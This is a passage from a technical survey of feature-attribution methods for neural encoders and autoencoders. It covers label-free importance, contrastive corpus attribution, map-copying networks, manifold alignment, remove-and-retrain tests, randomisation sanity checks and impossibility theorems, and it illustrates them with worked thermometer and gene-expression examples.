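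The first condition concerns the encoder, and the second concerns the data. A protein can be informative about a coordinate that does not depend on it, because it is correlated with another protein that the encoder does use. Conversely, a protein that affects the coordinate only in combination with others could fail the second condition.

Panizza and Cerione also tried to make the code more stable by averaging the codes of ten separately trained encoders, coordinate by coordinate. The averaged codes were much closer together across repetitions than the codes of single encoders. But coordinate 3 of one network need not correspond to coordinate 3 of another, for the reasons in the previous section, and averaging even unrelated quantities shrinks the distances between results. The smaller distances therefore don't show that the coordinates have a consistent meaning.

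### What the averages hide

An average of absolute values loses the direction of each effect, so two genes that push a coordinate in opposite directions can receive the same score. *LAIOR*, a 2026 method for single-cell data, keeps the sign by averaging the gradients over cells without taking absolute values. It then ranks genes by a weighted sum of the gene's correlation with the coordinate (weight 0.6) and the rescaled gradient (weight 0.4). Like Panizza and Cerione's two conditions, this score combines a fact about the data with a fact about the encoder.

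The problem with signed averages is that effects can cancel. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, independently take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. One coordinate is their sum, $z = x_1 + x_2$, and another is their product, $z = x_1x_2$. The table gives the three averages for either feature.

| Average over the data | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
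| Signed gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Signed gradient | 1 | 0 |

Neither version of gradient times input distinguishes the sum from the product, even though each feature's effect on the product reverses with the sign of the other feature. The signed gradient does distinguish them, but only by giving the product's features a score of zero, which makes them look irrelevant. Each feature's correlation with the product is also zero, so the combined score in LAIOR would be zero too.

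Averages also dilute effects confined to a few records. The smaller glioblastoma group had eight of the 158 patients. A gene that mattered only in that group would need a score there nearly twenty times as high to match the average score of a gene that mattered equally in all patients.

Gradient times input misses some effects even before scores are averaged. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines units that respond to the absence of something. Suppose a coordinate is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$ and $x_1$ is always 0 or 2. When $x_1 = 0$, the coordinate is on, but the score is zero because the input is zero. When $x_1 = 2$, the coordinate is off, so the gradient is zero and the score is too. The feature therefore scores zero in every record, even though it alone determines whether the coordinate is on.

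*What is Missing?* solves this for classifiers by also running the attribution on inputs from other classes, where the inhibiting feature is present and gets a negative score. In the example, Integrated Gradients from the reference 0 to the input 2 correctly gives −1. The attribution therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as the formula.

Small samples make all of these averages less reliable. *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin*, a 2026 study of a skin condition, had only 12 samples for a network with 2,000 input genes. It replaced a SHAP-based attribution with a simpler score, partly on the grounds that gradient-based attribution is unstable with so few samples.

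### One score for the whole code

Summing absolute scores over the coordinates is one way to get from single coordinates to the whole code. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed another, which they call label-free feature importance. They weight each coordinate by its value for the input they want to explain, so that a coordinate at zero contributes nothing. The method has three steps:

1. Run the encoder on $x$ and store the code $f(x)$ as a list of fixed numbers.
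2. Define an auxiliary function that compares this stored code with the code of any other input $\tilde{x}$:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x})\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x}).$$

3. Apply an ordinary attribution method to $g_x$, at the point $\tilde{x} = x$.

The auxiliary function $g_x$ has a single output, so there is no need to choose a coordinate. The attribution method must be linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their scores. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all qualify. Running the method once on $g_x$ then gives the same result as attributing every coordinate separately and adding up the weighted scores, with a fraction of the computation.

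If the attribution method is complete, the label-free scores $b_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0.$$

For Integrated Gradients with reference $r$, the constant $b_0$ is $g_x(r)$. The scores therefore sum to the squared length of the code minus its inner product with the reference's code.

With plain gradients, the label-free score is half the gradient of the code's squared length, so a feature that changes the code's direction but not its length gets a score of zero. For example, the encoder $f(x) = (\cos x, \sin x)$ moves the code around a circle, and its only input has a gradient score of zero everywhere. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it compares the input with a separate reference point. With the reference 0, it gives a score of $1 - \cos x$.

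Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on the encoders from a denoising autoencoder for handwritten digits, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR, which learns codes for photographs without a decoder. They replaced the highest-scoring input features with reference values and measured how far the code moved. The reference values came from a black image for the digits, the average normal heartbeat for the recordings, and a blurred copy of each photograph.

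The code moved sharply after the first few replacements and then more slowly. In every case it moved much further than it did when features were replaced at random, and Integrated Gradients did best on all three encoders. For the digits, error also rose more when a new autoencoder was trained on data without the top-scoring pixels than when random pixels were removed. If we set aside general doubts about masking tests, these results show that high-scoring inputs do move the code, with distance measured in the code's own units.

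### The dependence on the code's scale

Those units are arbitrary, as the previous section showed. For the encoder $f(x) = x$ with two features and the input $x = (1, 2)$, the stored code is (1, 2), so $g_x(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x}_1 + 2\tilde{x}_2$. With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the scores 1 and 4.

If the encoder multiplies the first code coordinate by 3 and the decoder divides it by 3, the stored code becomes (3, 2). The auxiliary function becomes $9\tilde{x}_1 + 2\tilde{x}_2$, which gives the scores 9 and 4. The first feature now ranks above the second, although every reconstruction is the same.

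Shifting the code can distort the scores even more. If the encoder subtracts 2 from the second coordinate and the decoder adds it back, the stored code is (1, 0), the scores are 1 and 0, and the second feature seems to have no role. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify their weights on the grounds that an inactive unit outputs zero. This is true after a ReLU, but their digit encoder ends in a linear layer, where an output of zero has no special meaning.

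| Change to the code (undone by the decoder) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Any rotation or reflection | 1 | 4 |
| First coordinate times 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Second coordinate minus 2 | 1 | 0 |

Rotations and reflections do not change label-free scores because they preserve inner products. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove invariance for exactly these transformations. Trained linear autoencoders with an L2 penalty can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the code, so label-free scores are well defined for them, but most networks have no such guarantee.

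The masking test can't detect the problem because it uses the same arbitrary units. Setting the first feature to zero moves the original code by 1, and setting the second to zero moves it by 2. After the rescaling, the distances are 3 and 2, so the test would confirm both rankings.

One could remove the dependence by subtracting the average code and then linearly transforming it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the first step of ICA. The inner product of two such codes is the same after any invertible linear change of the original coordinates. However, a coordinate that hardly varies, perhaps because it carries only noise, then counts as much as the others.

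Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four encoders for handwritten digits. They trained one to reconstruct images, one to remove noise, one to fill in missing pixels and one to classify the digits. The correlations between the encoders' label-free saliency maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, which they liken to the agreement between two people's eye movements over the same picture. They conclude that encoders trained for different tasks rely on different parts of an image.

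The task may well be responsible for the disagreement, but the comparison does not include how much two encoders disagree when trained on the same task from different starting weights. Such encoders can also differ in the scale and origin of their codes, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

### Separate factors can share pixels

Attributing the coordinates of a code one at a time would make more sense if they had clear meanings. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined this with two kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement, the beta-VAE and the TC-VAE. For both handwritten digits and dSprites, a set of simple shapes, they trained 20 models of each kind at each value of $\beta$ (1, 5 and 10). The codes had three coordinates for the digits and six for the shapes. For every model, they computed a saliency map for each coordinate and averaged the correlations between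 the maps.

They expected the maps to be more distinct with a larger $\beta$, which puts more pressure on the coordinates to be independent. On the digits, the rank correlation between $\beta$ and the similarity of the maps was −0.15, a slight effect in the expected direction. On the shapes it was +0.43, so the maps became more alike as $\beta$ increased.

Even the models with the most distinct maps were hard to interpret. One coordinate responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to its edges in a similar image, and several coordinates sometimes responded to the same region.

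Consider a horizontal bar with its left edge at $a$ and its right edge at $b$. Its centre is $(a+b)/2$ and its width is $b - a$. A perfectly disentangled code would have one coordinate for the centre and one for the width, but each depends on both edges. The slopes with respect to the edges are (½, ½) for the centre and (−1, 1) for the width, so if we take absolute values, both maps highlight the two edges equally.

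Crabbé and van der Schaar give the same explanation for dSprites, where edges reveal both the position and the size of a shape. In the bar example, however, the signs distinguish the two coordinates, so they go too far in concluding that combining the maps of all coordinates sacrifices no interpretable information. Still, a map of which parts of an image affect a coordinate often fails to show what the coordinate measures.

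### Comparing the code with chosen examples

Label-free attribution finds the input features that keep the code from changing much. *RELAX* (2021) hides random parts of an image and computes the cosine similarity between the original code and the new one. A pixel gets a high score if the code stays similar when that pixel is visible. *RELAX* also estimates the uncertainty of each score, and *REPEAT* (2024) is meant to improve these estimates. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the codes, but it can change if a single coordinate is rescaled.

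Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that similarity to the input's own code may mean little to a person. A feature could score highly because it keeps the code away from a region that corresponds to no real input. Their method, COCOA, lets the user pick two groups of examples, a corpus $C$ and a foil $F$, and attributes the function

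$$\gamma(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \cos\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} \cos\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(v)\big).$$

A high score now means that a feature moves the code towards the corpus and away from the foil. For the glioblastoma data, the corpus could be the eight patients in the small group and the foil a sample of the other patients. The scores for one patient would show which genes make the encoder place that patient near the small group. This is closer to what a doctor would want to know than a ranking of genes by their effect on 30 unnamed coordinates.

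Lin and colleagues tested COCOA by adding the top-scoring pixels to a blurred image and tracking the probability that a classifier, given the code, assigned to the corpus's class. With Integrated Gradients on an X-ray network, the area under the resulting curve was 0.807 for COCOA, compared with 0.631 for the label-free target. COCOA also scored higher on ImageNet photographs (0.422 compared with 0.362), but slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.386 compared with 0.403), although it did better on CIFAR-10 when they removed pixels instead.

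These tests favour COCOA somewhat, since the corpus gives it information about the class that the label-free method lacks, but they do show that COCOA can use that information. People already understand the examples in the corpus, so they can interpret the attributions without naming the code's coordinates.

Attribution sometimes requires a neutral input for comparison, and a good one isn't always available. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) studies encoders that turn a latitude and longitude into a code, using an attribution method that needs a neutral input to subtract noise. For text, an empty string works, but every location on Earth is a valid input. The study uses the north pole because the training data contain few or no samples from there. This is a reasonable heuristic, though an encoder's output in a region without training data could be almost anything.

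A code can also be explained by the training examples that most influenced it, as Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2025) do in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*. On a large census dataset, their method revealed that the model used demographic features as proxies for income. Explanations by example can vary even more between encoders than saliency maps do. In the comparison of four encoders trained on digits, Crabbé and van der Schaar found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.12 between the encoders' importance scores for training examples.

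### Encoders trained to copy a map

Some methods produce a code without an encoder to differentiate. Biologists often use t-SNE or UMAP, which place records on a two-dimensional map so that similar records lie close together. In their standard form, these methods compute positions for a whole dataset at once and give no formula for mapping a single record to its position.

Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, supply the missing formula by training a neural network to copy the map. If $z^{(m)}$ is the position of record $x^{(m)}$, they minimise

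$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \big\|\hat{f}(x^{(m)}) - z^{(m)}\big\|^2.$$

They then apply Integrated Gradients to each coordinate of the copy $\hat{f}$ and add up the absolute scores. In a variant called MEDAL, they also train a decoder to reconstruct the records from the map. The resulting autoencoder's code has to match a map made in advance, so its coordinates can't change between training runs as they do in a plain autoencoder.

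On a t-SNE map of small digit images, Jung and colleagues compared their scores with those from a classifier trained to recognise the digits. The average correlation per image was 0.38 for the plain copy, 0.34 for the variant with a decoder, and close to zero for BIR and LIMEADE, two earlier methods that fit simple models around each point. A method based on the gradients of t-SNE itself took 14 hours and returned values near zero everywhere.

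The classifier's scores show which pixels help to tell digits apart. They are the right standard for comparison only if t-SNE arranged the images by the same pixels, and nobody knows whether it did. The correlations therefore show that the scores being tested are plausible, but not that they are correct.

The biological results are similar. On a map of immune cells with 6,912 genes, the highest-scoring genes for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, both well-known markers of that cell type. Known markers also ranked highly for natural killer cells, which had no distinct region on the map. On a map of mouse brain cells, the top ten genes for astrocytes included no consistent markers. The decoder also reconstructed those cells poorly, which Jung and colleagues sensibly treat as a warning.

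They acknowledge that a network can reproduce a map's coordinates without using the inputs as the original method does. The two thermometers from the first section are an example. If a map's coordinate is the reading of the first thermometer, a network that uses only the second will reproduce it exactly on every training record, and attribution would then credit the second thermometer.

### Slopes estimated from neighbouring points

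Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, explain the same kinds of map without training a network. Near any one record, a smooth map is roughly linear, and its slopes form a Jacobian matrix. FADEx estimates this matrix from the data in four steps:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the record $x$, typically about 10% of the dataset.
2. For each neighbour, compute how its features and its map position differ from those of $x$.
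3. Fit the matrix $\hat{J}$ that best predicts the differences in position from the differences in features. Closer neighbours get more weight, and a ridge penalty discourages large entries.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to $\hat{J}$. This gives the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ in feature space to which the map responds, and the amounts $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2$ by which it stretches them.

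The score of feature $j$ on a two-dimensional map is

$$\phi_j = |v_{1j}\,x_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\,|v_{2j}\,x_j|.$$

Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging the map leaves this score unchanged, apart from small effects of the penalty, but stretching one axis changes it. For $x = (1, 2)$ and the code $(x_1, x_2)$, the second feature scores twice as high as the first. For the code $(3x_1, x_2)$, with exact slopes, the first feature scores 1 and the second 0.67, so the order flips, as it did for label-free attribution.

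The factor $x_j$ also makes the score depend on the zero point of each measurement. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 293 kelvin, so switching from Celsius to kelvin would multiply the temperature's score by almost 15 even if the map stayed the same.

Meneses and colleagues tested FADEx on synthetic data with 12 features and three clusters, each with a different group of four features shifted by 2 or −2. In each cluster, FADEx gave the four shifted features the highest scores. But a method that assigned the same slope to every feature would have produced much the same pattern. The score includes $|x_j|$, and the shifted features were typically several times larger in absolute value than the unshifted ones, which lay between 0 and 1.

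A more informative test used images of digits with 64 features. When the 15 features that FADEx scored highest were removed from the images of zeros and the map was recomputed, the cluster of zeros largely broke up on both UMAP and t-SNE maps. Removing the features chosen by LXDR, an earlier method, had much less effect on the UMAP map. ClusterShapley, which uses the cluster labels, did about as well as FADEx.

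They also found that the scores for different mapping methods agree. On measurements of dry beans, the average rank correlation was 0.84 between t-SNE and UMAP and 0.65 between t-SNE and LLE. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the scores for every map contain the same factor $|x_j|$.

The estimated slopes keep the direction of each feature's effect, which the scores discard. Each column of $\hat{J}$ is an arrow that shows where a record would move on the map if one feature increased slightly. On a UMAP map of breast tumours, the arrows for a feature reflecting how much the area of the cell nuclei varied within a sample pointed from the boundary between the groups towards the malignant cases.

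This estimation is unnecessary for an autoencoder, because software can compute the encoder's exact Jacobian. The exact and estimated matrices can also differ, because the exact one gives the trained function's slopes in every direction, including those in which the data never vary, while FADEx estimates its matrix only from differences between real records. If two features are always equal, the ridge penalty makes FADEx split the slope evenly between them, so each thermometer would get about half the credit even if the map had used only one.

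## Redundant inputs, unseen inputs and tests of attributions

The two thermometers also show why training records can't settle how an encoder uses its inputs. The readings are equal in every record, so $x_1 = x_2$. Take the encoder and decoder

$$z = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2, \qquad \hat{x} = (z, z),$$

where $a$ can be any number. If both thermometers read $t$, the code is $at + (1-a)t = t$ and the reconstruction is $(t, t)$. Every value of $a$ reconstructs the data perfectly, so nobody can find $a$ by watching the network process such records.

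The attributions still depend on it. The table gives Integrated Gradients scores for the record (20, 20) with the reference (18, 18), then the codes for that record and for a pair of unequal readings.

| $a$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Code for (20, 20) | Code for (20, 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 6 | −4 | 20 | 14 |

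The scores in each row sum to 2, as completeness requires. Reading the weights or trying unequal inputs reveals $a$, but its value describes only this network, because every row fits the records equally well.

Something other than the data therefore has to determine $a$. Suppose the decoder stays fixed and gradient descent trains the two encoder weights. Because the inputs are always equal, both weights get the same update at every step. Their difference never changes, so $a$ depends on the random starting weights. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, their sum has to reach 1 while their difference stays at 0.4, so they end at 0.7 and 0.3, giving $a = 0.7$.

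Weight decay, the L2 penalty from the linear case, removes this dependence. The penalty is proportional to $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1/2$, so every training run ends near that value even though other values of $a$ fit the data equally well. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would not do this, because $|a| + |1-a|$ equals 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1.

Real thermometers never agree exactly, and their small disagreements do carry some information. The reconstruction error for one record is

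$$\big(a^2 + (1-a)^2\big)(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the average reconstruction error is 0.01 at $a = 1/2$ and 0.02 at $a = 1$. Equal weights now give a lower error, but the difference is tiny when the room's temperature varies by several degrees, and gradient descent responds slowly to such small differences.

### Gradients that point away from the data

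Records with many correlated features usually fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, often called the data manifold. At any record, the directions that stay within this region form its tangent space. The thermometer data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the encoder's gradient splits into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

$$(a,\; 1-a) = \left(\tfrac12,\; \tfrac12\right) + \left(a - \tfrac12\right)(1,\; -1).$$

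The first part is the same for every $a$. The second is the part that training on exact copies leaves free.

Someone could exploit this freedom to disguise a model. Adding $100(x_1 - x_2)$ to the code leaves the code and reconstruction of every training record unchanged, but the added term dominates the attributions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) counters such changes by projecting attributions onto the tangent space, where the original and altered models have the same attributions. It estimates the tangent space with an autoencoder, using the directions in which the decoder's output moves most when the code changes. The drawback is that the projection gives (½, ½) for every thermometer encoder, including one that ignores the second thermometer.

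Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space. For this they needed images whose tangent space they knew exactly. They trained a VAE on handwritten digits, drew random codes from its prior, and decoded them into new images with 1,024 pixels but only 10 underlying dimensions. The decoder's Jacobian gives the tangent space at each image. They then trained a classifier on these images to more than 99% accuracy and computed

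$$\frac{\|\text{projection of the attribution onto the tangent space}\|}{\|\text{attribution}\|}.$$

A random vector would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The classifier's gradient scored 0.31 on average, and gradient times input scored 0.40. A gradient that scores 0.31 has only about 10% of its squared length in the tangent space. On all six datasets in the study, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of an input) scored higher than the plain gradient.

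Accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier's gradients align with the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can make no test errors while almost half of its gradients lie in that space and almost half are at right angles to it. On the digits, alignment rose quickly at the start of training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

Adversarial training, which adds small changes to the inputs meant to mislead the network, raised the score to 0.68. It trains the network on inputs just outside the data, where ordinary training imposes few constraints. Denoising has a similar effect on the thermometer encoder. If each input has independent noise and the target is the clean reading, the error is again proportional to $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so training sets $a = 1/2$.

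Bordt and colleagues argue that an attribution is a good explanation only if it aligns with the tangent space. In 600 comparisons of two attributions for the same digit, people chose the better-aligned one as more structured 315 times and the other 143 times. But an attribution can look structured and still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a random vector from the tangent space gets a perfect alignment score of 1 despite having no connection to the classifier, so they treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on the question. The part of a gradient outside the tangent space correctly describes how the network responds to small unfamiliar changes, which matters to anyone who expects a sensor to fail.

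### Repeated training

Training several networks from different random seeds shows which attributions depend on the starting weights. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that with correlated features, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties, not that attributions sum to a change in output.

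They argue that retraining can produce equally good models that rely on two features in opposite orders, like thermometer encoders with $a = 0.7$ and $a = 0.3$. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so unless it ranks the features as tied, it is wrong for one of the models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed supervised models on 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it produced ties between interchangeable features, and the average no longer describes any one network.

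Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems. With weight decay, every thermometer encoder ends near $a = 1/2$, so the scores agree because of the penalty. A method that returned the same ranking for every model would also be perfectly stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) notes that its stability measure can reach its maximum for a completely unfaithful method.

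Changing only the seed can also understate how much attributions differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made equivalent predictions and found that most of the disagreement in their attributions was between kinds of model, such as trees and linear models. Attributions also differed considerably among neural networks, which the paper's theory does not explain. Researchers would therefore need to vary the architecture and the penalty as well as the seed to claim that the data determine a feature's role in a code.

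### Masking and retraining

The most common test of an attribution replaces the highest-scoring features with reference values and measures how far the output moves, as in the tests of label-free attribution in the previous section. Replacing the first reading in (20, 20) with the average of 18 changes the code from 20 to $20 - 2a$, which correctly reveals $a$. But the encoder's training data contained no inputs like (18, 20). A nonlinear network's output may move after masking mainly because the input is unlike the training data, rather than because information was lost.

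Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

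They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues showed why step 3 matters in a simulation with 16 features, four of them informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

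On three large image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random rankings. Averaging the squared scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, or taking the variance of those scores, did much better.

However, retraining changes the question, because the new network may use different features from the old one. The table shows the effect of removing one reading from the record (20, 20) on the thermometer encoder with $a = 1$, which reads only the first thermometer.

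| Test | Remove first reading | Remove second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average, 18 | Code moves by 2 | Code does not move |
| Replace with a value typical for the other reading | Code does not move | Code does not move |
| Remove from all records and retrain | No loss | No loss |

Only the first row shows which thermometer this encoder reads. After retraining, the remaining thermometer is enough to reconstruct both readings, so neither looks important. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy is removed, and they remove features in stages to detect this. Retraining measures whether the removed features carry information that the remaining ones lack, which is a property of the data and the chosen architecture.

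Bordt and colleagues, for example, ranked the pixels of their digits by the tangent space alone, without using the classifier, and this ranking did better on ROAR than any of the attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also warns that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the attribution method. It recommends reporting other properties of the attributions alongside the score, such as how sharply they vary from pixel to pixel.

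The second row of the table applies the conditional rule from the first section to masking. The network then receives only realistic inputs, but when the other thermometer reads 20, the only plausible replacement for the first reading is 20. The code can't change, so the test doesn't detect that the encoder relies on the first thermometer.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews several other ways to handle the masking problem. One is to train a substitute model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, though the substitute may use features differently from the original. Another is to fill the gaps with a generative model, such as a VAE, but a poor one will fill them with unrealistic values. For images, a further option is to blur the masked region. For a network that will receive readings from broken sensors in use, the simple replacement may be the most relevant method, because (18,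 20) is then a realistic input.

A network's reliance on a feature can be easy to misread even when the network sees only familiar inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ and $x_2$ are independent. Suppose $y$ is the pressure in a tank, and heat makes a gauge's reading $x_1$ too low by $x_2$, which a second instrument measures. An encoder with the coordinate $z = x_1 + x_2$ recovers the pressure exactly. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $x_2$ is 1, and masking $x_2$ changes the code, even though $x_2$ and $z$ are independent in the data.

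Features like $x_2$, which help only by cancelling noise in other features, are called suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) cites earlier work showing that faithfulness tests give higher scores to methods that assign importance to suppressors. This is a fault if the aim is to find features associated with pressure, but correct if the aim is to describe the encoder, because the encoder does add $x_2$. Editing $x_2$ in the computer changes the code, whereas heating the real gauge changes both readings and leaves the code unchanged.

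The weights alone can't distinguish these cases. As Haufe and colleagues point out, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent measurements, the same weights of 1 and 1 would combine two separate pieces of information. Panizza and Cerione's second condition, that a protein's level must be informative about the coordinate, would exclude a suppressor, but applying it requires information about the data as well as the weights.

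### Randomised weights

A more basic test checks whether an attribution depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new attributions with the originals at each stage. They also compared attributions from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with those from normally trained networks. Autoencoders have no labels to shuffle, so only the first test carries over directly.

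Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed scores lost almost all rank correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were randomized, but maps of the absolute scores still looked like the object in the picture.

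Gradient times input can produce a convincing saliency map that shows nothing about the encoder, because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on black, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the map shows the digit even for an untrained network.

Later work gave reasons to doubt the test's results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which cites that work, explains that some structure from the input and the sizes of the activations survive when the upper layers are randomized,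 which can keep similarity scores misleadingly high.

Researchers still use the test, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and reports an unfavourable result for one of its own methods: the maps from before and after randomisation of the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Passing the test is also weak evidence of correctness, because a method that returned the gradient with its sign reversed would pass as easily as the gradient itself.

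### A limit on complete and linear attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some failures affect the whole family of attribution methods that are both complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Three functions of a single feature illustrate the problem. The feature's value is 1 and its reference value is 0.

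| Function $h(x)$ | $h(0)$ | $h(1)$ | Score at $x = 1$ | $h(1.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $\min(2x,\, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(2x,\, 3 - 2x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Completeness requires the score to be $h(1) - h(0) = 1$ in every row, but a small increase in the feature raises the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. No rule based only on the score can predict which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because we can build such a model by adding functions like these, one for each feature.

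The theorem states this as a limit on tests. Suppose someone wants to decide between two possible behaviours near an input, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature, using any rule based on the attribution. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it, and let $p_2$ be the same for the second. Then

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1.$$

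Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution gives one half for each, which is just as good.

The proof assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the small neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model to have either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and compensate for it outside. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption, and so do encoders, since a code coordinate is just a function of the inputs.

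The theorem rules out a general guarantee that these scores reveal local behaviour, identify spurious features, or show someone how to change a decision. It does not show that they fail on every trained network, because a trained network may be much smoother than the worst case. Completeness and linearity can coexist, as they do in Integrated Gradients, although Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that they cannot.

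Querying the model directly avoids the limit. To find out whether the output rises with a feature, the user can increase the feature and run the model again, as in the last column of the table. This measures the behaviour in question, whereas a complete score has to account for the whole difference from the reference. For questions about a neighbourhood, the user can sample many points in it, since running a small encoder many times takes little compute. One query is enough for the thermometers, because the input (20, 21) gives the code $21 - a$.

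Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the theorem to overly general assumptions and propose keeping linearity while giving up completeness. They define scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other models from these functions. This alone does not solve the problem in the table, because with a single feature, the formula they derive in their introductory example reduces to the output, which is 1 for all three functions.

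The plain gradient, which is not complete, does distinguish the three functions, with slopes of 1, 0 and −2. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient reveals little about a model unless we already know something about it. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient at one point is not informative, because functions with the same value and gradient there can behave in almost any way elsewhere. For example, a function that follows a straight line with tiny, steep ripples has gradients that reflect only the ripples.

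Gradients become informative when the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP scores become informative for shallow decision trees. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties or certify that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Someone who publishes saliency maps for an encoder could likewise report how much the gradients change near the input.

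*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features together. In the first table of this section, the two thermometers' scores sum to 2 for every $a$, so a joint score would be the same for every training run. We would still need to inspect a particular encoder's weights, or give it unequal readings, to find out which thermometer it uses.

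## From the code to the output: reading the decoder and the whole network

In one respect the decoder is easier to study than the encoder. Its outputs are the original features, which have names, so anyone can change a code coordinate, decode the result and see which features moved. Researchers call this a latent traversal. It has four steps:

1. Encode an input $x$ to get its code $z = f(x)$.
2. Choose a coordinate $j$ and a list of values for it.
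3. Put each value in place of $z_j$, keep the other coordinates fixed, and decode.
4. Compare each output with the unchanged reconstruction $g(z)$. (A comparison with $x$ would include the reconstruction error.)

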